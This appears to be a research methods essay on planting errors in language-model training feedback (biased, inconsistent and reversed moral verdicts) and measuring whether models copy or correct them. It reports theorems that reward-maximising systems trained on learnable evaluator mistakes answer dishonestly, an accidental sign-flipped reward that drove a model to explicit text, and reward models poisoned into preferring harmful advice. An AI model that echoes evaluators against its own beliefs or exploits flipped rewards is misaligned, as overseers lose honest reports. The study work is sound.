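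Demski expects a student to stop correcting its teacher's mistakes when it is strong enough and has enough data, because it can then model the mistakes too. The students that Burns and colleagues tested in 2023 had not reached that point, and the strongest copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a small language model, since strong models have learned much about how humans behave. This matters particularly for moral errors, because familiar human prejudices appear often in a model's training data. A model may therefore need only a few biased verdicts to start reproducing such a prejudice.

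EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models on 25 datasets. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of them. On the other four, which included three of the ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so there was no gap to recover. Even a small model trained on these ETHICS labels makes almost no mistakes on similar cases, so an experimenter who wants moral errors from this source has to plant them.

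EleutherAI's explanation for the results is that the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the correct rule, but the student gives the correct rule a higher prior probability. This fits the coding example, because a rule with a high prior probability takes few bits to describe. On this account, whether a model corrects a planted error depends on how strong the feedback is relative to what the model learned earlier.

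### Models with no earlier training

The student models in these language tasks had already been trained on a lot of correct text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed that advantage by training models from scratch on mathematics that was half wrong.

The main training sets contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random version, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent version, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule, which might be to expand a(b + c) as ab + c.

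The usual test asks whether a model gives more probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is misleading when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and a model simply matches the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model has no preference for correct answers. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers together:

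share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of exactly 50%, no matter how many wrong answers are possible. The results for the main training sets were as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: share | Random errors: usual test | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
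| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

(The coherent results include only problems whose correct and wrong solutions were equally long, because shorter solutions tend to get more probability.)

With random errors, the largest model preferred correct solutions, though much less strongly than the usual test suggested. Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, which lowers their shares, so their low shares don't show that they preferred errors. In a related test where the training data contained no errors, the smallest model had a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. With coherent errors, no model showed a preference for the correct solutions.

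Krestnikov also varied how often the errors occurred. When each correct solution came with four random errors, a model that matched frequencies would have favored the correct solution 20% of the time, but the 86-million-parameter model favored it 36.1% of the time. When coherent errors were in the majority, models favored them more often than they occurred. Models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons when coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

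In these training sets, nothing indicated whether the next solution would be correct. A planted group bias is different, because the patient's group predicts the wrong verdict. Krestnikov's closest test to this case varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear. Each wrong answer was a correct product plus an offset. In three versions, the last digits of one, two or three numbers in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added. The table gives the results for models with 474 million parameters.

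| What determined the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem, in a way the model failed to learn | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The share was above 50% when the model could not predict the wrong answer and below 50% when one digit was enough to predict it. The same contrast appeared at every size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. However, a share below 50% does not prove that the model preferred the errors, because the model may only have been less confident in the correct answer. With the one-digit rule, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the rule produced.

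### Whether compression explains the pattern

Two experiments by Krestnikov failed to establish that models prefer correct answers because correct rules take fewer bits to describe.

The first experiment used several false rules for each type of problem and assigned them to problems at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the score on the usual test from 47% to 79%. This was weaker support than it looked, because the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided the remaining probability between two wrong answers, which made each one easier to beat.

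The second experiment used a single false rule and lengthened it by giving it a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If compression were the mechanism, the correct answer's share should have risen as the table grew. In the largest model, its share against all the answers the rule could have produced was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that appeared in training, because the model had not fully learned the longer tables and was spreading its probability over their entries.

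Krestnikov therefore treats compression as a possible interpretation, not a measured mechanism. The coding example needs the same caution because it correctly describes what training rewards, but a real model may not find the most compact rule. Models also don't adopt every coherent error. The false rule with one stored number was perfectly consistent, yet models of every size still favored the correct answer.

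The work also suggests that when a model can choose among several verdicts or write a free answer, experimenters should add up the probability of all the incorrect answers. The usual test is fair when the only possible verdicts are "acceptable" and "wrong", because there is then just one way to be mistaken.

### What a perfectly capable learner would do

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly when people cannot check all its answers. In their model, an evaluator gives a reward of 1 if the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. They call a system robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution of cases.

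The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given everything the system can observe, the answer the evaluator most likely believes differs from the answer that is most likely true.

- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own best guesses.
- **Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other cases. If the training method has no preference among robustly capable systems, it may still produce one that gives the evaluator's answers.

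Theorem 5.1 follows from comparing expected rewards. Suppose the evaluator condemns the nurse in 80% of cases where the patient in more pain belongs to the group. Then condemning the nurse in such a case earns an expected reward of 0.8 and approving earns 0.2, so a system that maximises reward condemns. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator errs in a random 10% of cases, the correct verdict earns an expected 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1.

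When there are two possible verdicts, a planted error is a learnable mistake in this sense only if it affects more than half of the cases that carry its cue. If the evaluator in the example condemned the nurse in only 40% of cases about group members, approval would still earn the model more reward.

Both theorems assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is right about what it observes. Theorem 5.1 covers almost all situations with one decision and one reward, provided that the best way of answering depends on the distribution of cases and that the system's answers don't affect anything else that influences the reward. The theorems also concern questions with true answers. The argument about reward still works if an experimenter replaces the truth with the clean verdict, but calling the system dishonest would also require claiming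 that it has moral beliefs and that they agree with the clean verdict.

If a fully capable learner must reproduce learnable mistakes, reproducing them is not evidence that a model fails to understand a moral case. The system in Theorem 5.1 has the right answer but outputs the wrong one because training rewards it. This is another reason to ask for verdicts in more than one format.

If the model corrects the error instead, training has not made it fully capable in the theorem's sense, because it could earn more reward by reproducing the error. The cue may have been hard to learn, the training short, or the model's earlier knowledge strong. Real training always has limits of this kind, and the theorems do not predict how they affect different errors. An experiment can measure which errors a model learns first, how much feedback it needs to learn each one, and how far each error extends to new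 cases.

An experiment with learnable errors shows how much contrary feedback it takes to move a model away from the clean verdict, but it cannot show what the model would have learned from perfect feedback. With perfect feedback, judging well and predicting the evaluator earn the same reward, as in Theorem 5.2. When a learnable error is planted, predicting the evaluator earns more.

### When correction is only prior knowledge

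Sometimes a model gives the clean verdict because the feedback barely affected it. Albrecht and colleagues gave GPT-3 short commonsense cases from ETHICS, with labelled examples in the prompt. It judged 92.5% of new cases correctly when the example labels were correct, and still judged 80.3% correctly when they were random.

Albrecht and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was relying on the statistics of its training data instead of reasoning about the prompt, although the second result alone might suggest that it had detected the bad labels and corrected them. The bad labels lowered accuracy by about 12 points, but most of the correct verdicts probably came from what the model had already learned. These labels were in a prompt and did not change the model's weights, so training on random labels could have a different effect.

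An experimenter can check whether the model ignored the feedback by making part of that feedback impossible to guess. For example, the evaluator could replace "acceptable" and "wrong" with two invented words, so that the model has to learn from the feedback which word means which. If the model then uses the words correctly on ordinary cases and also gives the clean verdict on cases where the planted error applies, it has learned from the feedback without adopting the error. It may still be relying on earlier knowledge to reach those clean verdicts.

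### Choosing a pattern that can give either result

A planted error is informative only if the model could plausibly learn and reproduce it, and could also plausibly recover the clean verdict.

| | The model can work out the clean verdict | The model cannot work it out |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can learn the error** | Either reproduction or correction is possible | Reproduction is almost certain |
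| **The model cannot learn the error** | The model gives clean verdicts, whatever its moral ability | Its verdicts show little about either |

The experimenter can check both conditions before planting the error. To test whether the clean verdict is available, they can ask the untrained model to judge the cases. To test whether the error is learnable, they can train a copy to detect the cue without any moral verdicts, for example by sorting cases by whether the nurse used the left hand.

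The second check also makes comparisons between kinds of error fairer. Suppose a model needs 50 examples to learn to recognize a left-handed nurse, but 2,000 to learn to tell from indirect descriptions which patient is in less pain. If it later reproduces the taboo more often than the reversed welfare judgment, the reason may be that left-handedness is easier to recognize than pain. The experimenter can reduce this difference by stating each patient's pain plainly, or by describing the nurse's left-handedness less directly, until the model needs about the same number of examples to learn each cue.

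## Inconsistent verdicts on equivalent cases

If a nurse has only one dose to give to either A or B, "the nurse gives A the dose" and "the nurse denies B the dose" describe the same act. An evaluator that approves of the first but condemns the second has made a mistake, and people can agree on that even if they disagree about what morality requires.

### The principle and its limit

The underlying principle is that if one act is wrong and another is acceptable, the acts or their circumstances must differ in some other way. The British philosopher R. M. Hare's related principle of universalizability commits anyone who calls an act wrong to saying the same of every act with exactly the same general features. The identities of the people involved are not general features, so people cannot justify judging their own acts differently merely because the acts are theirs.

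Two separate acts are never exactly alike, so the experimenter has to claim that their differences don't matter. This claim is easiest to defend when both cases describe the same act in different words.

The principle doesn't show which verdict is wrong, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, point out. Suppose each case has one correct verdict out of two, and let I be the share of pairs that receive opposite verdicts. Every inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, and every consistent pair contains either none or two. Therefore

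I/2 ≤ share of verdicts that are wrong ≤ 1 − I/2

An evaluator who is inconsistent on 20% of pairs gets between 10% and 90% of verdicts wrong, and even a perfectly consistent evaluator could get every verdict wrong.

An experiment that only measures consistency doesn't need to establish which verdict in a pair is wrong, so it can use cases whose correct verdict people dispute. The screening procedure would otherwise remove these cases.

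### Testing whether two wordings are equivalent

The best-known test of how wording affects choices is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group of participants chooses between program A, which will save 200 people, and program B, which has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chooses between program C, under which 400 people will die, and program D, which has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. A and C are equivalent, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, and only 22% of the second group chose C.

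Choosing A under one wording and D under the other is not strictly a contradiction, because someone may think both programs are acceptable. Gaines (2025) notes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that preferring a certain outcome to a gamble is a matter of taste, not an error. The puzzle is why the wording moved so many people in the same direction. Planted errors should use verdicts such as "acceptable" and "wrong" instead of choices, because the same act can't be both.

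The psychologist David Mandel objected that the two wordings may not be equivalent, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, A is better than C and the typical answers make sense. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, describe Mandel's test, which added the word "exactly" before the numbers. With the usual wording, 58% chose the certain program when it mentioned lives saved and 26% when it mentioned deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe and Leif repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong effect of mentioning lives saved rather than deaths when "exactly" was included.

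Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, give another reason to doubt Mandel's explanation. If people read the numbers as minimums, a wording should have the same effect whether they see it first or second. But participants who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Some people may still read the sentences as Mandel suggests, so an experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by giving both numbers in both versions.

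Words can also suggest different motives. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, asked whether a man should make a noise that would draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. One version said the noise would result in the five being saved, and the other said it would result in the fisherman being killed. A reader suggested that "killed" might imply an intention to kill. Horvath replied that nothing in the case suggests one. Wiegmann added that intentions don't affect what the man should do, though they might affect how much we should blame him.

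The clinic example has the same weakness, because "denies" may suggest that B asked for the dose and the nurse refused out of spite. In a better pair, both versions begin by saying that the nurse has one dose, both patients need it, and A is in more pain. One version then ends "the nurse gives the dose to A" and the other "the nurse gives the dose to A, leaving B without one."

Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, hold that a feature can count in favor of one act but count against another, or make no difference to it. The pleasure an act gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but not if the pleasure comes from watching someone suffer. If particularists are right, no experimenter can write one list of irrelevant features that applies to every case. Whether the nurse knows A socially might not matter in a clinic that allocates doses by a strict rule, but it might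 matter where the nurse has discretion.

Particularists can still accept that two acts alike in every other respect must be alike morally. Their view therefore gives much more reason to doubt that two cases are morally equivalent when they differ in some fact than when only their wording differs. Wording matters morally only when the words are part of the act, as in a promise or an insult.

### How much wording and order affect people

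McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative wordings of moral problems. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. In studies that showed each person only one wording, d was 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger effects. If answers follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.50 means that a random person who read the positive wording would support the safer option more than someone who read the negative wording about 64% of the time. With a d of 0.22, this falls to 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

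Replications mostly support the disease result, but with a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 multi-laboratory report, found that ten of 13 psychological effects replicated consistently in tests on 6,344 people. According to Gaines, the disease result was one of the ten, at roughly 53% to 67% of its original size. In 2020, Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a version about COVID-19 and found a gap of about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. One of his wordings happened to make it more obvious that the options were equivalent. Most other replications from 2020 found an effect at least as large as the 2014 report did.

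Expertise in philosophy does little to reduce the effect of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. Asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering did not reduce the effect. Horvath and Wiegmann also found that the wording of the disease problem influenced philosophers, but the saved-or-killed wording of the shark case significantly affected only laypeople.

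The order of cases also affects people's verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to rate diverting a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it would kill one, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when people saw this case first, but 4.2 when they had just judged a case of killing one person more directly to save five (d = 0.62). Ratings of pushing someone into the boxcar's path changed much less with order (d = 0.18). Panels that set clean verdicts should therefore see cases in random order, and each member should judge both versions of a pair.

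Comparing groups doesn't show how many individuals a wording would sway. According to McDonald and colleagues, Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that about 80% of the intuitions were unaffected. They object that this difference isn't the probability that a wording changes a particular person's judgment. In the original disease problem, the gap between 72% and 22% implies that at least 50% of people would switch programs if they answered both versions independently. The true share could be as high as 94%, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. With a model, the experimenter can measure switching directly by asking about both versions in separate conversations.

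### What changes a model's verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how easily models change their verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, and used a model to rewrite each post in 11 ways. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict. The table shows how often verdicts differed from those on the original post with the standard instructions.

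| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface details, such as the weather or one removed sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to shift blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| The model received the post without instructions or answer options | 55.0% |

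Three runs on the same unedited post disagreed in 8.3% of cases, so surface edits had no clear effect. The added remarks sometimes contained new evidence, such as a claim that the other person had behaved this way before, so a changed verdict was not necessarily inconsistent.

The changes in point of view come closest to testing equivalent cases. Two reviewers checked 100 posts covering all kinds of rewrite and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. However, the models also received instructions that varied with the style of narration, which may have caused some of the changed verdicts. Verdicts changed most often where blame was least clear. Those that found no one at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those that blamed the other party.

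The form of a question can also change a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so the models' advice could reverse when the question was phrased the opposite way.

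Newer models still have such biases, but in different forms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models in 23 configurations, sometimes asking whether they approved of a course of action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. This distinguished preferences for a particular word, for an option's position, and for an affirmative verdict. Every configuration had at least one of these biases.

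Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking off had an apparent bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, mostly towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary reversed-question test but had a bias of 0.42 towards affirmative verdicts. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases of any kind.

Models may also favor inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of cases in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one version, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering only if the agent asks. In the other, the friend will do so unless the agent objects. Gemma 3 12B recommended inaction in both versions of 55% of the pairs, compared with 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Gemini also recommended action in both versions of 23% of the pairs, so its advice favored the same outcome in 71% of them.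 Llama 3.1 70B's advice did so in 84%, despite a higher rate of inaction than Gemini's.

These pairs are a risky choice for a planted inconsistency. Some philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so they could defend recommending inaction in both versions. Pairs that describe the same act in two ways leave less room for such a defence.

### Scoring pairs against a baseline

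Because models are already inconsistent, an experimenter who finds opposite verdicts after training can't assume that the planted error caused them. Some inconsistency is only random variation. Suppose a model approves of an act with probability p under either wording. If the experimenter samples one answer to each version, the two will differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model calls an act wrong with probability 0.9 under either of two wordings, and is asked once about each, its two answers will disagree in 18% of pairs even though the wording has no effect. The experimenter should therefore ask about each version many times or read the model's probabilities directly.

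Huang's method of scoring separates the model's view of an act from the effect of the wording. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the model approves of the act under the first and second wordings. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull of the wording = p₁ − p₂

Suppose that before training, the model approves of the nurse's act with probability 0.95 when the text mentions only A and 0.85 when it adds that B goes without. Its stance is 0.8 and the pull is 0.1. After training on planted errors, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the stance is 0.2 and the pull is 0.6. If the pull in the control model is still 0.1, the planted errors increased the pull by 0.5.

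The experimenter needs to test both the untrained model and the control, because training on consistent pairs may make a model more consistent. Both trained models should start from the same version. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues found strong biases towards "no" and inaction in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training.

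A small pull can understate the influence of the wording. If a model is almost certain that an act is acceptable, both probabilities stay close to 1, leaving little room for the wording to change them. Cases where the model is less certain show the influence more clearly, but verdicts on them also vary most between runs.

Answer format also matters. Huang asked models to state their decisions in free text and had two other models classify them. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results largely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a post without asking for a verdict, so the free-text answers often contained none. Experimenters should ask for a clear decision in the model's own words, as well as a yes-or-no answer.

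### Planting the error in two forms

An experimenter can tie an inconsistency to a particular wording or scatter it at random. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pairs of descriptions, and each pair describes one acceptable act in two ways. In 200 of the pairs, the second description ends with the phrase "leaving B without one." The other 800 use different rewordings. The set also contains pairs about wrong acts, so that a model can't succeed by approving of everything.

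In the first form, the evaluator condemns the act in all 200 versions that contain the phrase. In the second, the experimenter randomly picks 200 of the 1,000 pairs, then randomly picks one version from each for the evaluator to condemn. Both forms contain 200 wrong verdicts out of 2,000, but only the first gives the model a phrase that predicts the errors. If the phrase appeared in all 1,000 pairs and the evaluator always condemned it, half of the verdicts on acceptable acts would be wrong. If that many errors were scattered at random, the model would have no majority of correct verdicts to learn from.

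The two forms should produce different patterns on new pairs. Suppose the experimenter tests each model on 100 new pairs about acceptable acts, all with the phrase in the second version:

| Feedback | Condemns only the version with the phrase | Condemns only the version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors tied to the phrase | 60 | 4 |
| Errors scattered at random | 12 | 11 |

In the first row, when the model gives different verdicts on equivalent cases, it nearly always condemns the version with the cue phrase, so it has learned to treat the phrase as a sign of wrongdoing. When verdicts differ in the second row, the model condemns either version equally often, so the feedback has at most made it less certain.

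The tied form shows whether wording can override a model's earlier verdict on an act. It can also show which cue the model learned. If the model also condemns the nurse when a new description ends "so B gets nothing," it has learned a cue broader than a single phrase, perhaps that mentioning the person who loses out makes an act wrong. To check whether the model already tended to condemn such descriptions, the experimenter can train another copy with the error reversed, so that the evaluator condemns the version that mentions only A.

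The scattered form shows how much contradictory feedback a model can receive before its verdicts become unreliable. It also serves as a control for the tied form, since it has the same number of errors but no rule to learn. It can't show whether a model would learn the clean verdict over a rule that rewards inconsistency.

### Becoming consistent by adopting the wrong verdict

A model can also remove a contradiction by changing the correct verdict. Suppose an experimenter trains a model on the tied form and, during training, tests it twice on 100 new pairs about acceptable acts. In the first test, the model approves of both versions in 30 pairs and condemns only the version with the phrase in the other 70. In the second, its verdicts match in every pair, but it condemns both versions in 40 of them.

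| | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong | Consistent pairs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Trained model, first test | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Trained model, second test | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Consistency rises from 30% to 100%, but the share of wrong verdicts also rises. Correction rises from 30% to 60% on the versions with the phrase, where the planted error applies. On the versions without it, which the evaluator judged correctly throughout, the model goes from no mistakes to 40. An experimenter who reported only consistency would conclude that the trained model now did better than the control, although it gives more than five times as many wrong verdicts as the control.

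Something similar may happen in people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to rate diverting the boxcar and pushing someone into its path. When participants saw the diverting case first, 24% rated the two cases the same, compared with 45% when they saw the pushing case first. The increase came mostly from harsher ratings of diverting the boxcar. Philosophers dispute whether the two cases are morally equivalent, but the order in which people read them is no reason to judge either one more harshly.

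Experimenters should therefore report all the outcomes for each pair, including which version the model got wrong when its verdicts differed. Lee and colleagues recommend the same for prompts meant to reduce bias, because a prompt that makes a model favor inaction less often can make it favor action more often.

Counting the 40 matching condemnations as mistakes also depends on the clean verdicts being right. If the panel was least sure about those same 40 pairs, a critic could argue that the model had resolved the contradiction correctly.

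## Reversed welfare judgments

In a reversed welfare judgment, the evaluator ranks a state with more suffering above one with less, although the two are otherwise alike. The experimenter knows the direction of this mistake, whereas an inconsistency doesn't show which of two verdicts is wrong. In the clinic, the evaluator condemns the nurse for giving the only dose to patient A, who is in severe pain, instead of patient B, who is in mild pain.

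Hardly anyone would defend this ranking if all else were equal, but people do defend similar rankings when something else differs. The experimenter therefore has to write cases with no other difference that someone could use to defend the ranking.

### Cases on which theories of welfare agree

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Hedonists think it depends only on pleasure and pain. Desire theorists think a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. According to objective-list theories, things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

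These theories can rank the same two states differently. Suppose two runners badly want to finish a marathon. One finishes in pain, and the other drops out after a mile and rests comfortably. A hedonist may think the second runner had the better day. A desire theorist would say the first did, and so would an objective-list theorist who counts achievement. An evaluator who ranks the painful marathon higher has not clearly made a mistake.

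All the theories imply the same answer in the clinic if the text includes enough detail. For example, A is in severe pain, badly wants it to stop, and can't sleep or talk to visitors. B has a mild ache and would like it to go away, but sleeps and talks normally. The dose would relieve either patient completely. Giving it to A would remove more pain, satisfy a stronger desire and restore more of the goods on an objective list.

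The experimenter also has to rule out reasons for letting someone suffer. Retributivists believe that some wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so the experimenter should specify that neither patient has done anything wrong. Patient A might have agreed to go without the dose, perhaps to stay alert, so the description should include that both patients have asked for it. Pain can also bring a later benefit, as in physiotherapy. To exclude this, the experimenter can specify that the pain serves no purpose and that both patients will recover equally well.

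The utilitarianism part of ETHICS offers about 23,000 ready-made comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write two scenarios and rank them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Other workers then ranked the pairs again, and the researchers dropped those with substantial disagreement. In one pair, someone who expects a sweet taste eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod, and eating the pod is worse on any theory of welfare.

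These pairs need some rewriting, because they compare states instead of judging acts, and because only hedonists measure welfare by pleasantness alone. The experimenter could keep the pairs in which the less pleasant scenario is also unwanted and harmful, then add a choice. For example, one stranger is about to bite into the apple, another is about to swallow the pod, and a bystander has time to stop only one of them. The clean verdict is that stopping the stranger with the pod is acceptable, and the planted error is to condemn it.

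### Animals, future people and small harms

The verdict is less certain to be an error when the reversal covers only some kinds of suffering. How much less certain depends on what the evaluator compares.

Suppose a vet has one dose and two dogs, and the evaluator condemns treating the dog in more pain. Even someone who thinks dogs have no moral standing would not defend this verdict, because they would find either choice acceptable. But many people would agree with an evaluator that puts a person's headache ahead of a dog's broken leg. It is also unclear whether insects suffer at all.

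Many choices that affect the distant future also change who will be born. If a policy leads to the birth of people who suffer but still have lives worth living, it has not made any of them worse off, and some philosophers doubt that it wrongs them. Others think later suffering should count for less. The planted error is clearer if the same people will exist whichever option is chosen and the harms being compared would happen at the same time.

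When two outcomes differ only slightly, their ranking may be doubtful. Another ETHICS pair ranks learning on your birthday that you have cancer as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. Most people might agree, but the difference is slight compared with the cancer, and someone who dislikes birthdays could reasonably disagree. A fact that the case doesn't mention could also more easily outweigh a slight difference.

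The more doubtful verdicts a result includes, the fewer corrections experimenters can be sure are real. They should therefore report results for severe human pain separately from results for animals, future people and small harms.

### How a total reversal preserves the correct ranking

An evaluator who reverses every welfare comparison makes the most obvious error possible, but a model that reproduces it may understand welfare perfectly.

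A model can learn from ranked pairs by giving each scenario a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the sour apple scores −1 and the detergent pod −6. The model then ranks the apple higher with a probability of about 99.3%. If the evaluator reverses every pair, flipping the signs to give scores of 1 and 6 fits the new data exactly as well as the old scores fitted the original data. The model therefore needs just as much information about how bad each experience is.

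The amount of information in the rankings shows the same thing. Suppose an evaluator reverses a random share f of otherwise correct rankings of two scenarios. Each ranking then carries this much information about the correct order:

1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) bits

| Share of rankings reversed | Information per ranking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
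| 100% | 1 bit |

A model that ranks 95% of new pairs in the wrong order has learned as much about the correct order as one that ranks 95% correctly. A model that had learned nothing about the order would rank about 50% of them correctly.

The model may have learned only that "acceptable" and "wrong" have swapped meanings, rather than a reversed value, because an evaluator who swapped the words would give the same feedback. The experimenter can prevent this by including correctly judged cases about theft or broken promises that don't involve comparing suffering. If the model judges those correctly but reverses the welfare cases, it has not simply swapped the words.

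### The reward that OpenAI reversed by accident

OpenAI once trained a model on a reversed reward without meaning to. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how people read an excerpt from a book and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations. A reward model learned from their choices, and its scores then trained a language model. A penalty kept the language model's writing close to ordinary text. Training was meant to maximise

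reward − β × (distance from the original model's text)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A bug that someone introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. On its own, this mistake would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug reversed the penalty as well. In effect, the training maximised

−reward − β × (distance from the original model's text)

The model still wrote natural language, but training pushed it toward the lowest possible rating. It could have achieved this with sad stories, but the instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeller stop a training run.

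A reversed reward trains a model to give whatever answers the evaluator rates lowest, and these may not be the opposite of what the experimenter has in mind. If an evaluator of clinic cases scores evasive answers lowest, a model trained on the reversed scores may learn to evade questions, which would reveal nothing about how it ranks suffering. Reversed labels are safer because they specify which verdict the model should give.

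### Partial and cue-dependent reversals

An experimenter can also reverse only some of the comparisons. Suppose 10,000 of the ETHICS pairs survive screening.

| Reversal | What the experimenter changes | What new cases can test |
|---|---|---|
| Total | All 10,000 verdicts | Whether the model gives reversed verdicts at all |
| Partial | The 3,000 verdicts about bodily pain | Whether the reversal spreads to fear, grief or loneliness |
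| Cue-dependent | 3,000 random cases, which now take place on a Tuesday | Whether the model ranks correctly on other days |

The cue-dependent version deals best with the changed-sign problem. If the model ranks suffering correctly on Wednesday and backwards on Tuesday, it has clearly kept the correct ranking. The number of marked cases also matters. Clarke and colleagues ran one experiment with 30,000 training examples. A marked pattern appeared in 59% of test answers that contained the cue when 30% of the training examples carried it, but in none when all of them did.

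Reversing a model's judgments in one subject area may also reverse them in others. In the closest existing test, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) trained two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair had one answer with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and the labels favored the harmful one. Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in any of eight subject areas. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the seven other areas. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97%.

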